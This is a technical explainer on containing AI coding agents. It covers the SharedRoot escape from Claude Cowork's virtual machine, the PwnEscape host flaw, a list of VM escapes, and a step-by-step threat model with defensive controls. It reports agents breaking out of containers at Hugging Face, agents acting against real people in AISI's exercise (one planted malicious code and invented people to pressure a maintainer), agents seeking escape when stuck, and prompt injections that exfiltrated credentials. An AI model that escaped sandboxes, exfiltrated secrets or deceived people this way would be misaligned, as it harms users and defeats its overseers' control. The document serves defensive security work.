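On a Mac, Cowork runs the agent's commands in a Linux virtual machine built with Apple's Virtualization framework. The Hacker News reports that each session has its own temporary, unprivileged user account and a seccomp filter. A background service running as root gives the session access to the folders the user has connected.

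In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI disclosed a weakness in this design and named it SharedRoot. The Mac shared its entire file system with the virtual machine, with read and write access, but only root in the guest could see it. After the researchers connected one folder and sent the agent one short message, it read and wrote files all over the Mac without triggering a permission prompt.

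The agent became root in the guest by exploiting pedit COW, one of the kernel flaws that followed Copy Fail over the summer. Exploiting it requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which the agent obtained by creating a user namespace.

As root in the guest, the attacker requested files through the shared file system, and the Mac supplied them as configured, without any failure in Apple's hypervisor. Only a permission check in the guest's kernel kept the session from the user's login keys, and the attacker had already broken that kernel. The unprivileged account and the seccomp filter did not help because they depended on the same kernel.

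The attack gave the agent the logged-in user's access to files on the Mac, including login keys and cloud credentials, because Cowork's desktop app runs as that user. It did not make the agent root. SIP would still have protected the system's own files. TCC may have protected folders such as Documents, unless the user had already given the app access to them.

### Why a narrower share would have held

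If the Mac had shared only the connected folder, root in the guest could still have read and changed everything in it, but the host would not have supplied any other file. This would hold whether the attacker became root through pedit COW or a flaw nobody has found yet, because the host limits the share without relying on the guest's kernel.

Oren Yomtov, the principal researcher on SharedRoot, argues that faster patching can't solve the problem because there is nearly always another flaw that leads to root. Once an attacker has root, he says, the rest of the attack works as before. The number of kernel flaws found in 2026 supports his argument.

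Accomplish recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the larger share read-only. A read-only share is much weaker, because the agent could still read the login keys and send them anywhere the network rules allow. The host must enforce the restriction, because anyone with root in the guest can undo a restriction applied only there.

When a virtual machine can reach only some of the host's files, that limit still depends on the host process that serves them. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability record, describes a flaw in Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines. By default, anyone allowed to create a group of containers could change the file-sharing process's settings and make it serve the host's whole disk. Version 3.31.0 fixed this.

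Anthropic also warns of a mistake with symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A link in the shared folder can point outside it, so the software must follow the link before checking whether access is allowed.

Users can also share too broad a folder themselves. Anthropic advises administrators to allow access to the folders people work in, not to the whole home folder.

### How Anthropic responded

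Reports conflict on whether Anthropic fixed SharedRoot. The Hacker News writes that the flaw affected about 500,000 Mac users before a patch was released, but also that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* contains the same contradiction. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says only that Anthropic "addressed the issue".

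"Patched" most likely refers to a change in the default. At the time of the disclosure, the current version of Cowork ran the agent on Anthropic's servers unless the user chose to run it locally. Both news reports say that users who ran it locally were still exposed.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* does not mention SharedRoot. It says that local sessions remain available only for existing desktop installations, and on the Pro and Max plans only for tasks that users started on the device before 6 October 2026. Commands in these sessions still run in a Linux virtual machine, but the overview doesn't say how much of the disk that machine shares, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has removed the weakness.

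In a cloud session, the agent has to request local files through the desktop app and can get them only from connected folders. The limit on files therefore no longer depends on a kernel that the agent's commands can attack, but the user has to accept that Anthropic's servers process the files the agent opens.

Anthropic said in its May article that Cowork's virtual machine could access only the chosen folder and a settings folder. If the researchers' account is correct, this was true of the session's ordinary user but not of root in the guest. The article described Cowork's first version, so Anthropic may have widened the share later.

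According to the same article, two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an attacker became root there. Anthropic kept the other four minimal because the outer two were supposed to provide most of the protection. This is a sensible approach, but sharing the whole disk removes most of the outer protection for files.

One of Anthropic's network protections may have a similar weakness. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules allowed the upload because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers. Anthropic responded with a proxy that rejects requests carrying somebody else's key. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker with root there could presumably disable or bypass it.

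Anthropic rejected an earlier report about Cowork on Windows, in which the security company Armadin ran commands as root inside the sandbox and removed its network restrictions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said the report did not qualify because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. This is reasonable, since such an attacker can probably read the user's files anyway, but it would be a poor answer to SharedRoot, which began with a message to the agent.

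The SharedRoot researchers sent that message themselves, so their demonstration doesn't show how often instructions planted by a stranger would work. An Anthropic exercise in February suggests that disguised instructions can work. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude Code to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access could have stopped it.

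### PwnEscape and the host's network code

SharedRoot depended on how one product had set up its share, whereas PwnEscape is a flaw in the host's kernel. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found PwnEscape during a contest in which the cloud company Vercel offered up to $1 million in prizes for escapes from its sandbox, and disclosed it in October 2026.

The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, involves the checksum in a network packet, a number that helps the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can have the host calculate the checksum and specify where in the packet to write it. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that the host's kernel did not check that location well enough, so a guest could change part of a packet the kernel had already approved. The kernel still relied on its earlier check and could send some of the host's memory back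 to the guest. The researchers later found a way to write to the host's kernel memory too.

The fault is in Linux's ordinary network code, not in KVM or Firecracker. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the kernel's developers traced it to a version from 2008. A virtual machine keeps the agent away from most of the host's kernel, but the host still has to process packets the guest has prepared. Zhang's *Linux kernel* (2026) had reported another such flaw in August, which let a guest crash its host through the host's network device code.

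On Vercel's production servers, the researchers showed only that host memory leaked, at about 32 bytes per packet. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that they took full control of a host only on their own lab machines. Their tests also crashed a server and the virtual machines on it. Neither Clubic nor Cybernews found any confirmed attack outside this research.

The Linux kernel's CVE team rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8, according to iTnews. The scores differ because the lower one assumes that the attacker needs some privileges in the guest. The difference matters little for a virtual machine that confines an agent, because its owner should already assume that the agent may become root in the guest.

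The kernel's developers added a fix to the main kernel on 14 October. Gerke reports that Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, describes it as an extra safeguard and that a more thorough check of incoming packet information will follow. Customers cannot fix the flaw from inside the guest. The host's owner has to install a new kernel and restart the machine, which interrupts every guest on it. The German hosting company Netcup began restarting its servers, while its competitor Hetzner first installed a temporary filter. SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing some of their fixes at the end of October. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected.

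### What Firecracker's jailer would have limited

In the laboratory demonstration, the exploit made the Firecracker process run a function the researchers had chosen. The function ran as root because they had started Firecracker directly as root, without the jailer, a companion program that restricts Firecracker and is meant for production systems.

The jailer is a process-level sandbox. It takes away Firecracker's administrator rights and confines the process with namespaces, a seccomp filter and chroot. The host's kernel enforces these restrictions on Firecracker just as it would enforce Landlock rules on a coding agent. If the developer also uses Landlock inside the microVM, the guest's kernel enforces one sandbox around the agent and the host's kernel enforces another around Firecracker.

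This helps most when the flaw is in Firecracker. In April, AWS (2026) described such a flaw, CVE-2026-5747, which let root in the guest crash Firecracker. Under additional conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, an attacker might also have run code on the host. With the jailer in use, that code would run without administrator rights and with access to few files and a limited set of system calls. The attacker would usually need another flaw to take over the host.

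The jailer would also have made the PwnEscape demonstration less damaging, because the chosen function would not have run as root. But the exploit read and wrote the host's memory, including kernel memory. An attacker who can do this freely controls the kernel and can remove the jailer's restrictions, just as they could remove a Landlock domain. The researchers could write only 64 bytes at a time, and only in selected places, so escaping the jailer this way might take considerable extra work. It would still be unwise to rely on the jailer to contain PwnEscape on an unpatched host.

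### Containers against microVMs

Shortly before PwnEscape became public, Depthfirst warned that containers are no longer a security boundary. The company sells AI-based security products, so it has an interest in presenting AI-found flaws as a crisis. Cybernews quotes Depthfirst's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. That count is a poor measure of container risk, because the kernel's developers assign CVE numbers very liberally and many of the bugs are in code that a container cannot reach.

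But one flaw in the shared kernel was enough for OpenAI's agents to escape a container in July, so the argument doesn't depend on the count. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a container specialist, draws the same conclusion and advises against running untrusted work on a shared kernel.

Depthfirst recommends microVMs such as Firecracker or Kata Containers, but researchers also found ways to escape virtual machines in 2026. Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, also found several flaws in KVM. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026) describes one on Arm processors that gave a guest root on the host. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* covers Januscape, and The Hacker News (2026) covers Zapscape. Both affect Intel and AMD-type processors. In November, TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* credited Yomtov, by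 then at Terra Security, with another KVM flaw.

| Flaw (2026) | Faulty part | Conditions | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747, April | Firecracker | Root in the guest; more conditions for running code | A crash, possibly code on the host |
| ITScape, June | KVM on Arm | An Arm host | Root on the host |
| Januscape, July | KVM on Intel and AMD | Mainly hosts with nested virtualisation | Control of the host |
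| Zapscape, August | KVM on Intel and AMD | Control of the guest's kernel; nested virtualisation | Root on the host |
| PwnEscape, October | The host's network code | A common type of virtual network card | Host memory; root on the host in a laboratory |
| CVE-2026-99312, November | KVM on AMD | Root in the guest; nested virtualisation | Reading and writing host memory |

Nested virtualisation means running one virtual machine inside another. Three of the four KVM flaws in the table depend wholly or mainly on nested virtualisation, which most hosts can turn off. A company that runs microVMs inside rented virtual machines needs the feature, so its cloud provider has to leave it on and accept more risk.

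Several of the flaws on the list require root or kernel control in the guest, so an attacker who starts there as an ordinary user would first need another flaw. In a container, a single kernel flaw can take an ordinary user to the host. The list therefore doesn't show that microVMs are no better than containers. Ed Woodruff, a security engineer cited by Cybernews, says that Linux as a whole contains orders of magnitude more vulnerabilities than KVM. Needing two flaws is still not a complete defence, because agents are good at combining them and some microVM products give the agent root from the start. Yibelo's team also spent less than $700 on AI model use to find and exploit PwnEscape.

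Depthfirst is right that nobody should rely on an ordinary container alone to hold an agent that may attack the kernel. But "no longer a security boundary" goes too far if it suggests that containers are useless. A container can still stop a command from deleting the wrong folder or reading the login keys, provided the developer hasn't shared those files with it. Inside a virtual machine, it can also keep an agent from becoming root in the guest.

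Virtual machines create practical problems. When Cowork's whole agent ran inside one, any startup failure made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program back to the host. Only the commands it issues still run in the guest. The main program now reads and writes connected folders from outside the virtual machine, subject to the app's own permission checks. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the guest. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

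TecAdmin says that people who run virtual machines only for themselves face little risk from the November flaw, because an attacker would first need root in their own machine. That doesn't apply to a developer who uses a virtual machine to contain an agent, since the agent may be that attacker. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* recommends turning off nested virtualisation on affected hosts until a patched kernel is available. A developer whose agent doesn't need the feature can leave it off permanently, but still has to keep the host's kernel up to date.

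## Writing a process-level sandbox into a threat model for AI agents

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and which controls should prevent it. For a coding agent, the sandbox's file rules are one of those controls. The 2026 cases help determine how much protection to attribute to them, and two more are relevant in addition to those already described.

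At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents became root, apparently without exploiting a kernel flaw. OpenAI describes an agent that controlled one container, used the cluster's own management interfaces to enter a more privileged one, and from there reached the host machine. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in a single container to having administrator access across several clusters. Another agent found credentials on a worker machine that let it read about that machine and its container, but the cluster rejected its requests for anything more.

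In the other case, there were no reports of an agent becoming root. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with several models, in virtual machines that had open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented people who pressed the maintainer to accept it. None of the agents tried to break out of the virtual machine.

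| Case (2026) | What the rules were attached to | How the attacker became administrator | The shared part that failed | What still limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, April | A process or a container | By altering the cached copy of a program that runs as root | The kernel's page cache | A separate kernel, or a filter on the faulty interface |
| ExploitGym, 9 July | A sandbox inside a virtual machine | Not stated | The package store | Network controls outside the machine, until the agent got round them through the package store |
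| Hugging Face, 11–12 July | A container | Through the cluster's management interfaces | The cluster's management software | Narrow credentials on one worker machine |
| ExploitGym, 19 July | The package store's container | With a published kernel exploit | The host's kernel | An alert about credentials, after which staff stopped the runs |
| Claude Cowork, July | A user session in a virtual machine | With a kernel flaw, through a user namespace | The Mac's file share | The Mac served files with only the logged-in user's rights |
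| AISI's exercise, July | A virtual machine | It did not need to | The open internet connection | A human reviewer, then an alert about unusual traffic |
| PwnEscape, October | A virtual machine | With a flaw in how the host handles packets | The host's network code | In the laboratory, nothing |

The attackers in the table used something that the confined program shared with other programs or had permission to reach. None of them got out through a mistake in a list of permitted folders. The controls that helped were outside the kernel the attacker had started from, except for the filter against Copy Fail.

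### Step 1: name the conduct and the position

Suppose the developer's company moves its agents off the laptops and onto a shared build machine, a virtual machine on a company server. Five developers now run their agents there. The developer's agent upgrades the project's libraries overnight, with nobody watching, and reads web pages and package notes that strangers wrote.

The first entry in the threat model is the conduct that the controls have to resist. An agent may simply make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder. It then has whatever rights it started with, so the furthest position to assume is root inside the sandbox, and only if somebody started it as root. (Membership of the docker group is an exception.)

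If the agent follows instructions planted in a web page, the attacker chooses the commands and may supply a ready-made exploit. The developer should then assume that the attacker has root outside the sandbox or controls the kernel, at least on a machine where a published fix has not been installed.

An agent may also look for a way out of the sandbox on its own because it is stuck. It could reach the same positions and may attack every service it can contact. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to behave this way. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so checking that a task is solvable reduces the risk but does not remove it.

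The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents in August. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then write down what is in scope and what the agent must never do. The NCSC also warns that an agent may lose a constraint during a long task, when its software compresses the earlier conversation to save space. The developer can repeat the constraint, but should not treat this as a technical control.

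The overnight agent reads text from strangers, which may contain planted instructions. It may also get stuck on a failing test and deliberately search for a way around the sandbox. The developer therefore includes both threats in the model and assumes that either could lead to control of the build machine's kernel.

### Step 2: list the assets by where they are

The agent's copy of the repository, the other four developers' projects and a cloud token in the developer's home folder are all on the same kernel. Anyone with the token can change anything in the company's cloud account.

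**On the same host** but in another virtual machine is the key with which the company signs its releases.

**Elsewhere** are the main copy of the repository, on a code-hosting service, the cloud account itself, and the server that collects logs.

It is easy to leave credentials off the list. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, found tokens in Git repositories, command histories and settings files. Command-line tools often store them there without the user noticing. On a shared machine, the developer has to check every account, because root outside the sandbox can read them all.

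The list should also include each service the agent may contact. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that an attacker who takes over such a service also gains the service's connections, as happened with OpenAI's package store. GitLab recommends treating any internal service as internet-facing if untrusted code can reach it.

AI providers offer tools, such as web search, that run on the providers' own servers. METR's *Isolation Levels*, the manual for the research organisation's testing software, warns that a sandbox's network rules do not govern these tools. METR advises treating them as network access and leaving them off for high-risk tests that do not need them.

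### Step 3: find the control that still works

For each asset, the developer asks which control would remain at each position. A check inside the agent's own program is the weakest candidate. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, and three similar ones. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who took over that code could also bypass the check. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that an application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot observe what the command then does.

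The kernel's file rules do not have that weakness, and they count in the two middle columns of the table below but not in the last one.

| Asset | Command under the rules, no root | Root inside the sandbox | Root outside, or control of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's copy of the repository | None, since the agent has to write there | None | None |
| Colleagues' projects | Landlock and ordinary permissions | Landlock, for reading and writing, if the launcher dropped the dangerous capabilities | None |
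| Cloud token | Landlock, if no rule covers its folder | Landlock, on the same condition | Only the limits on the token itself |
| Release-signing key | The hypervisor and the other machine's own access rules | The same | The same, if the host is up to date |
| Main copy of the repository | The agent's rights on the hosting service, and review before merging | The same | The same |
| Logs already sent | The log server's refusal to change old entries | The same | The same |

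The cloud token is the worst entry because it gives access to the whole cloud account, and nothing on the build machine protects it from an attacker who becomes root outside the sandbox. The developer could move the token to a broker, a small service on another machine that issues temporary tokens. Each temporary token might last 15 minutes and allow changes only to a test environment.

An attacker who controls the build machine's kernel could still request new tokens from the broker, because the requests would come from the right machine. Until the company cuts off or wipes that machine, the protection comes from the tokens' narrow scope, since they open only the test environment. After that, the 15-minute limit makes any tokens the attacker still holds expire.

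The entry for the main repository depends on human reviewers. If the agent's account can propose changes but not merge them, a colleague has to approve each change before it is merged. A careful reviewer stopped the malicious code in AISI's exercise, but AISI notes that several cases were close and depended on human vigilance.

The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real sandbox. Suppose the rules stop 99% of harmful attempts in which the attacker has no root, and none in which the attacker gains root outside the sandbox or control of the kernel. If *r* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gains either, the share that succeeds is *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.01.

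| Attempts that gain root | Success if the rules stop 99% of the rest | Success if they stop 99.9% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 10.9% | 10.1% |

Better file rules are well worth the effort when attackers rarely get root. They cut successes by more than four-fifths in the top row but make almost no difference in the bottom row. A control on another machine that stopped nine in ten attempts, whatever the attacker's rights, would reduce the 10.9% success rate to about 1.1%, as long as it didn't tend to fail on the same attempts as the sandbox.

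These are also figures for a single attempt. If each attempt had a 1.1% chance of success, an agent that made 100 independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent learns from its failures and many agents can use one successful route, as OpenAI found in July. The file rules can therefore do very well in a test that counts single commands and still fail against an agent that keeps trying for hours.

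### Step 4: write down the conditions and test them

Each entry in the table of controls holds only under certain conditions. The developer should write down each condition with a harmless test for it, and decide in advance what happens if the condition fails. The seven days and the 15 minutes below are example values, not recommendations.

| Condition | What depends on it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The running kernel is at most seven days behind the distribution's fixes | Protection from published exploits | Compare the running version, not just the installed one, with the distribution's list |
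| The kernel supports Landlock ABI 10 or later | The port and local-service rules | Start the agent on an older kernel and confirm that it refuses to run |
| The launcher has dropped all capabilities | The entries for root inside the sandbox | List the capabilities of a command the agent has started |
| The agent cannot create user namespaces | Keeping it away from additional kernel code | Request one from inside the sandbox |
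| The agent cannot reach Docker's socket | Keeping it from using Docker's root rights | Try to connect from inside |
| The network gateway permits only listed destinations | Control over data leaving the machine | Contact an unlisted server that the company owns |
| Tokens expire after 15 minutes | Limiting later use of a stolen token | Use an expired one |
| Logs leave the machine and stay unchanged | Investigation after an attack | Send a marked entry, then try to delete it with the build machine's own credentials |

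The first test checks the running kernel version because a new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart. A build machine that runs for months without one may have every fix installed but still be using the old kernel.

A sandbox can help by refusing to start when a condition fails. METR's software has a "strict" level that rejects a job rather than run it without a required control. This is safer than the best-effort approach, but METR still recommends a small trial run and a check of what the sandbox can reach.

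Test results can mislead when the agent runs on a substitute kernel. Inside gVisor, a process can create a user namespace and appears to have no seccomp filter. Both would be worrying in an ordinary container, but here the namespace exists only within gVisor, and the host applies the real filter to gVisor itself. METR therefore judges an escape test by whether the model reached the host. The developer's test for user namespaces would need the same change if the agent moved to gVisor.

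The threat model should record exceptions too. None of METR's hardened environments can give a job access to a graphics processor. Users who need one can allow an exception, but the job's container then shares the host's kernel, even at the strict level. For untrusted code, METR suggests compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval or using separate hardware.

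### Controls that do not depend on the agent's kernel

NVIDIA's red team could often extract secrets from an agent even when network rules blocked a direct upload. It gave the agent a series of ordinary-looking tasks that failed, until the agent displayed the secret in the chat while trying to find out why. NVIDIA therefore advises keeping long-lived secrets out of the agent's environment and revoking each temporary token when its task ends.

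In METR's system, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the requests to the AI model. METR gives that program a short-lived token, never the provider's key. Docker's microVM sandboxes offer developers a similar arrangement. The University of Cambridge tells its staff that when they sign in to Claude from inside one, the session token stays on the host. The agent also gets its own Docker service inside the microVM and cannot see the host's, so it can build containers without the host's dangerous Docker socket.

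A network limit enforced on the build machine fails if an attacker compromises that machine's kernel. Process-level network rules are also coarse. Sakkinen's tool Landstrip uses Landlock to reproduce the file policy of Anthropic's sandbox. Sakkinen says version 0.3.0 also covers most of the network policy, but not lists of permitted and forbidden domains.

METR's strictest setting keeps the list of allowed destinations in a proxy outside the virtual machine and gives the virtual machine no network card, so an attacker with root inside it cannot add a destination. OpenAI's new network layers serve the same purpose.

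The company in the example could let its gateway pass traffic only to the code-hosting service, the package store, the broker, the log server and the AI provider. The package store then needs its own limits. GitLab recommends letting the store contact only the public package collections it serves, and blocking the administrative functions that a machine downloading packages never uses. An alert on any call to those functions would also be useful, because normal package traffic varies little.

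The company can also use the gateway to stop the agent. The NCSC says ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that operators should be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. If the attacker controls the build machine, a stop command sent there may do nothing, but the gateway can still drop the connection.

METR copies the host's system logs to a separate service, so they remain available if the machine is lost. A machine that fails before its logging program starts may leave no copy there. The build machine's own entries are reliable only until an attacker controls its kernel, but the gateway's record of connections remains useful after that.

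Somebody must also read the logs in time. AISI's agents acted on the open internet between 25 and 28 July, and general security monitoring detected this only on the last day. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is adding real-time monitoring that can block an action during a test. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run autonomous agents during office hours, when staff are available, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The developer's overnight job should also run during office hours first.

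The company could replace the shared build machine with one virtual machine per agent and delete it after each job. Colleagues' projects would then no longer be on the machine whose kernel the agent can attack. NVIDIA recommends either this or rebuilding the machine regularly, for instance weekly, because old environments accumulate code, credentials and tools that an attacker can use.

Deleting a virtual machine does not delete what the agent left in shared storage or online accounts, and later agents can use it from a fresh machine. In OpenAI's tests, later agents found a stolen signing key in the package store, and AISI's agents reused GitHub accounts that an earlier agent had created. The company should give agents read-only access to the package store and a separate place for their results.

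### Where published guidance differs

Organisations give different advice on sandboxing agents mainly because they are guarding against different behaviour. NVIDIA's first guide, which its *AI Red Team* page dates to 30 January 2026, is about planted instructions. It makes three controls mandatory: limits on network access, a ban on writing outside the project folder, and a ban on writing to the agent's configuration files, even inside that folder. It recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. NVIDIA admits that, with only the mandatory controls in place, kernel flaws can still give an attacker full control of the host.

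That order of priorities was reasonable in January, before Copy Fail. Its later guide still accepts Docker as a possible sandbox if the operator hardens it against escape. After the summer's events, a separate kernel should be mandatory for any agent that runs unattended on a machine with other people's work.

OpenAI, METR and AISI test models that may attack the sandbox deliberately, and they place more emphasis on the kernel boundary. OpenAI requires virtual machines for risky or untrusted code. METR's strict level normally requires gVisor or a virtual machine. Its ordinary level, for tasks that cannot run at the strict level, usually means a plain container. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers containers for general use and virtual machines for high-risk tests, and rates isolation separately for tools, host and network. In AISI's own incident, the agents had a strong boundary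 around the host and almost none around the network, which shows why separate ratings are useful.

National cyber agencies give more general advice. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is the New Zealand edition of joint guidance that agencies from five countries published on 1 May. In the Australian edition, ASD's ACSC suggests considering lower-risk ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. A fixed script might do some of the developer's library upgrades without an agent.

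The NCSC's August advice is more concrete. It sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection and a model hosted on site. A similar scale for computing ranges from running the agent alongside other work to running it on dedicated hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises keeping the agent, its supporting services and the model on separate infrastructure where possible. The organisation must choose its own level on both scales, so they work best after the developer has finished the first three steps.

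Sources disagree on whether an agent should run as root inside its sandbox. METR allows it at the strict level, with only six capabilities, and Sakkinen recommends passwordless sudo in a disposable container, but NVIDIA's OpenShell does not let an agent run as root. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because METR normally puts a separate kernel beneath the root account, and Sakkinen does the same with gVisor. Where the sandbox shares the host's kernel, NVIDIA's rule is better.

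NVIDIA also wants a person to approve each exception every time, and wants some files to stay blocked even with approval. If the software remembered an approval, an attacker could repeat the action later. Because of approval fatigue, asking every time is workable only if the standing rules already cover nearly everything the agent does.

The organisations broadly agree that containment should not rely on the model's own restraint alone. The NCSC and NVIDIA both say that prompts and built-in safeguards are not enough, and AISI says that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect it. OpenAI puts more effort into training and steering the model, but has also strengthened the outer controls.

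### What the stronger arrangements cost

NVIDIA says the overhead of virtual machines is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its language model, but it can be large when the agent's work starts many short programs. In its strictest virtual machine, which had half a processor, METR measured about 35 starts a second in a loop that started one program after another, against 410 in a less restricted version of the same machine. At those rates, a build that started 10,000 short programs in sequence would take nearly five minutes instead of 24 seconds.

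That difference arises because each program in the strictest version has to wait until the system has recorded its start, not because of the virtual machine itself. With 64 loops running at once, the two versions were equally fast, so a build that runs many tasks in parallel may lose little speed.

Virtual machines and lists of permitted sites also create problems for the people who set up the jobs. METR's virtual machines have fixed amounts of memory, cannot run most 32-bit programs, and may take a few minutes to start the first time they use a large image. The strictest one also stops after moving about 8 GiB of data. Someone has to keep the list of permitted sites up to date, and a forgotten site may go unnoticed until a download fails overnight.

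One isolation layer can also stop another from working. METR can run jobs in small virtual machines on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor, but bubblewrap fails there because these machines have no user namespaces. Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap for their Linux sandboxes, so a developer who ran either agent in such a machine would lose the inner sandbox or have to choose another environment. Landlock doesn't need user namespaces, so a sandbox built on it should avoid the problem if the guest's kernel includes Landlock.

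For the overnight upgrades, a few extra minutes per build hardly matter, so the developer can accept the slower machine with full recording. During the day, when somebody is waiting for each test, a virtual machine that doesn't delay every program start is probably the better choice, used with the same broker, gateway and log server.
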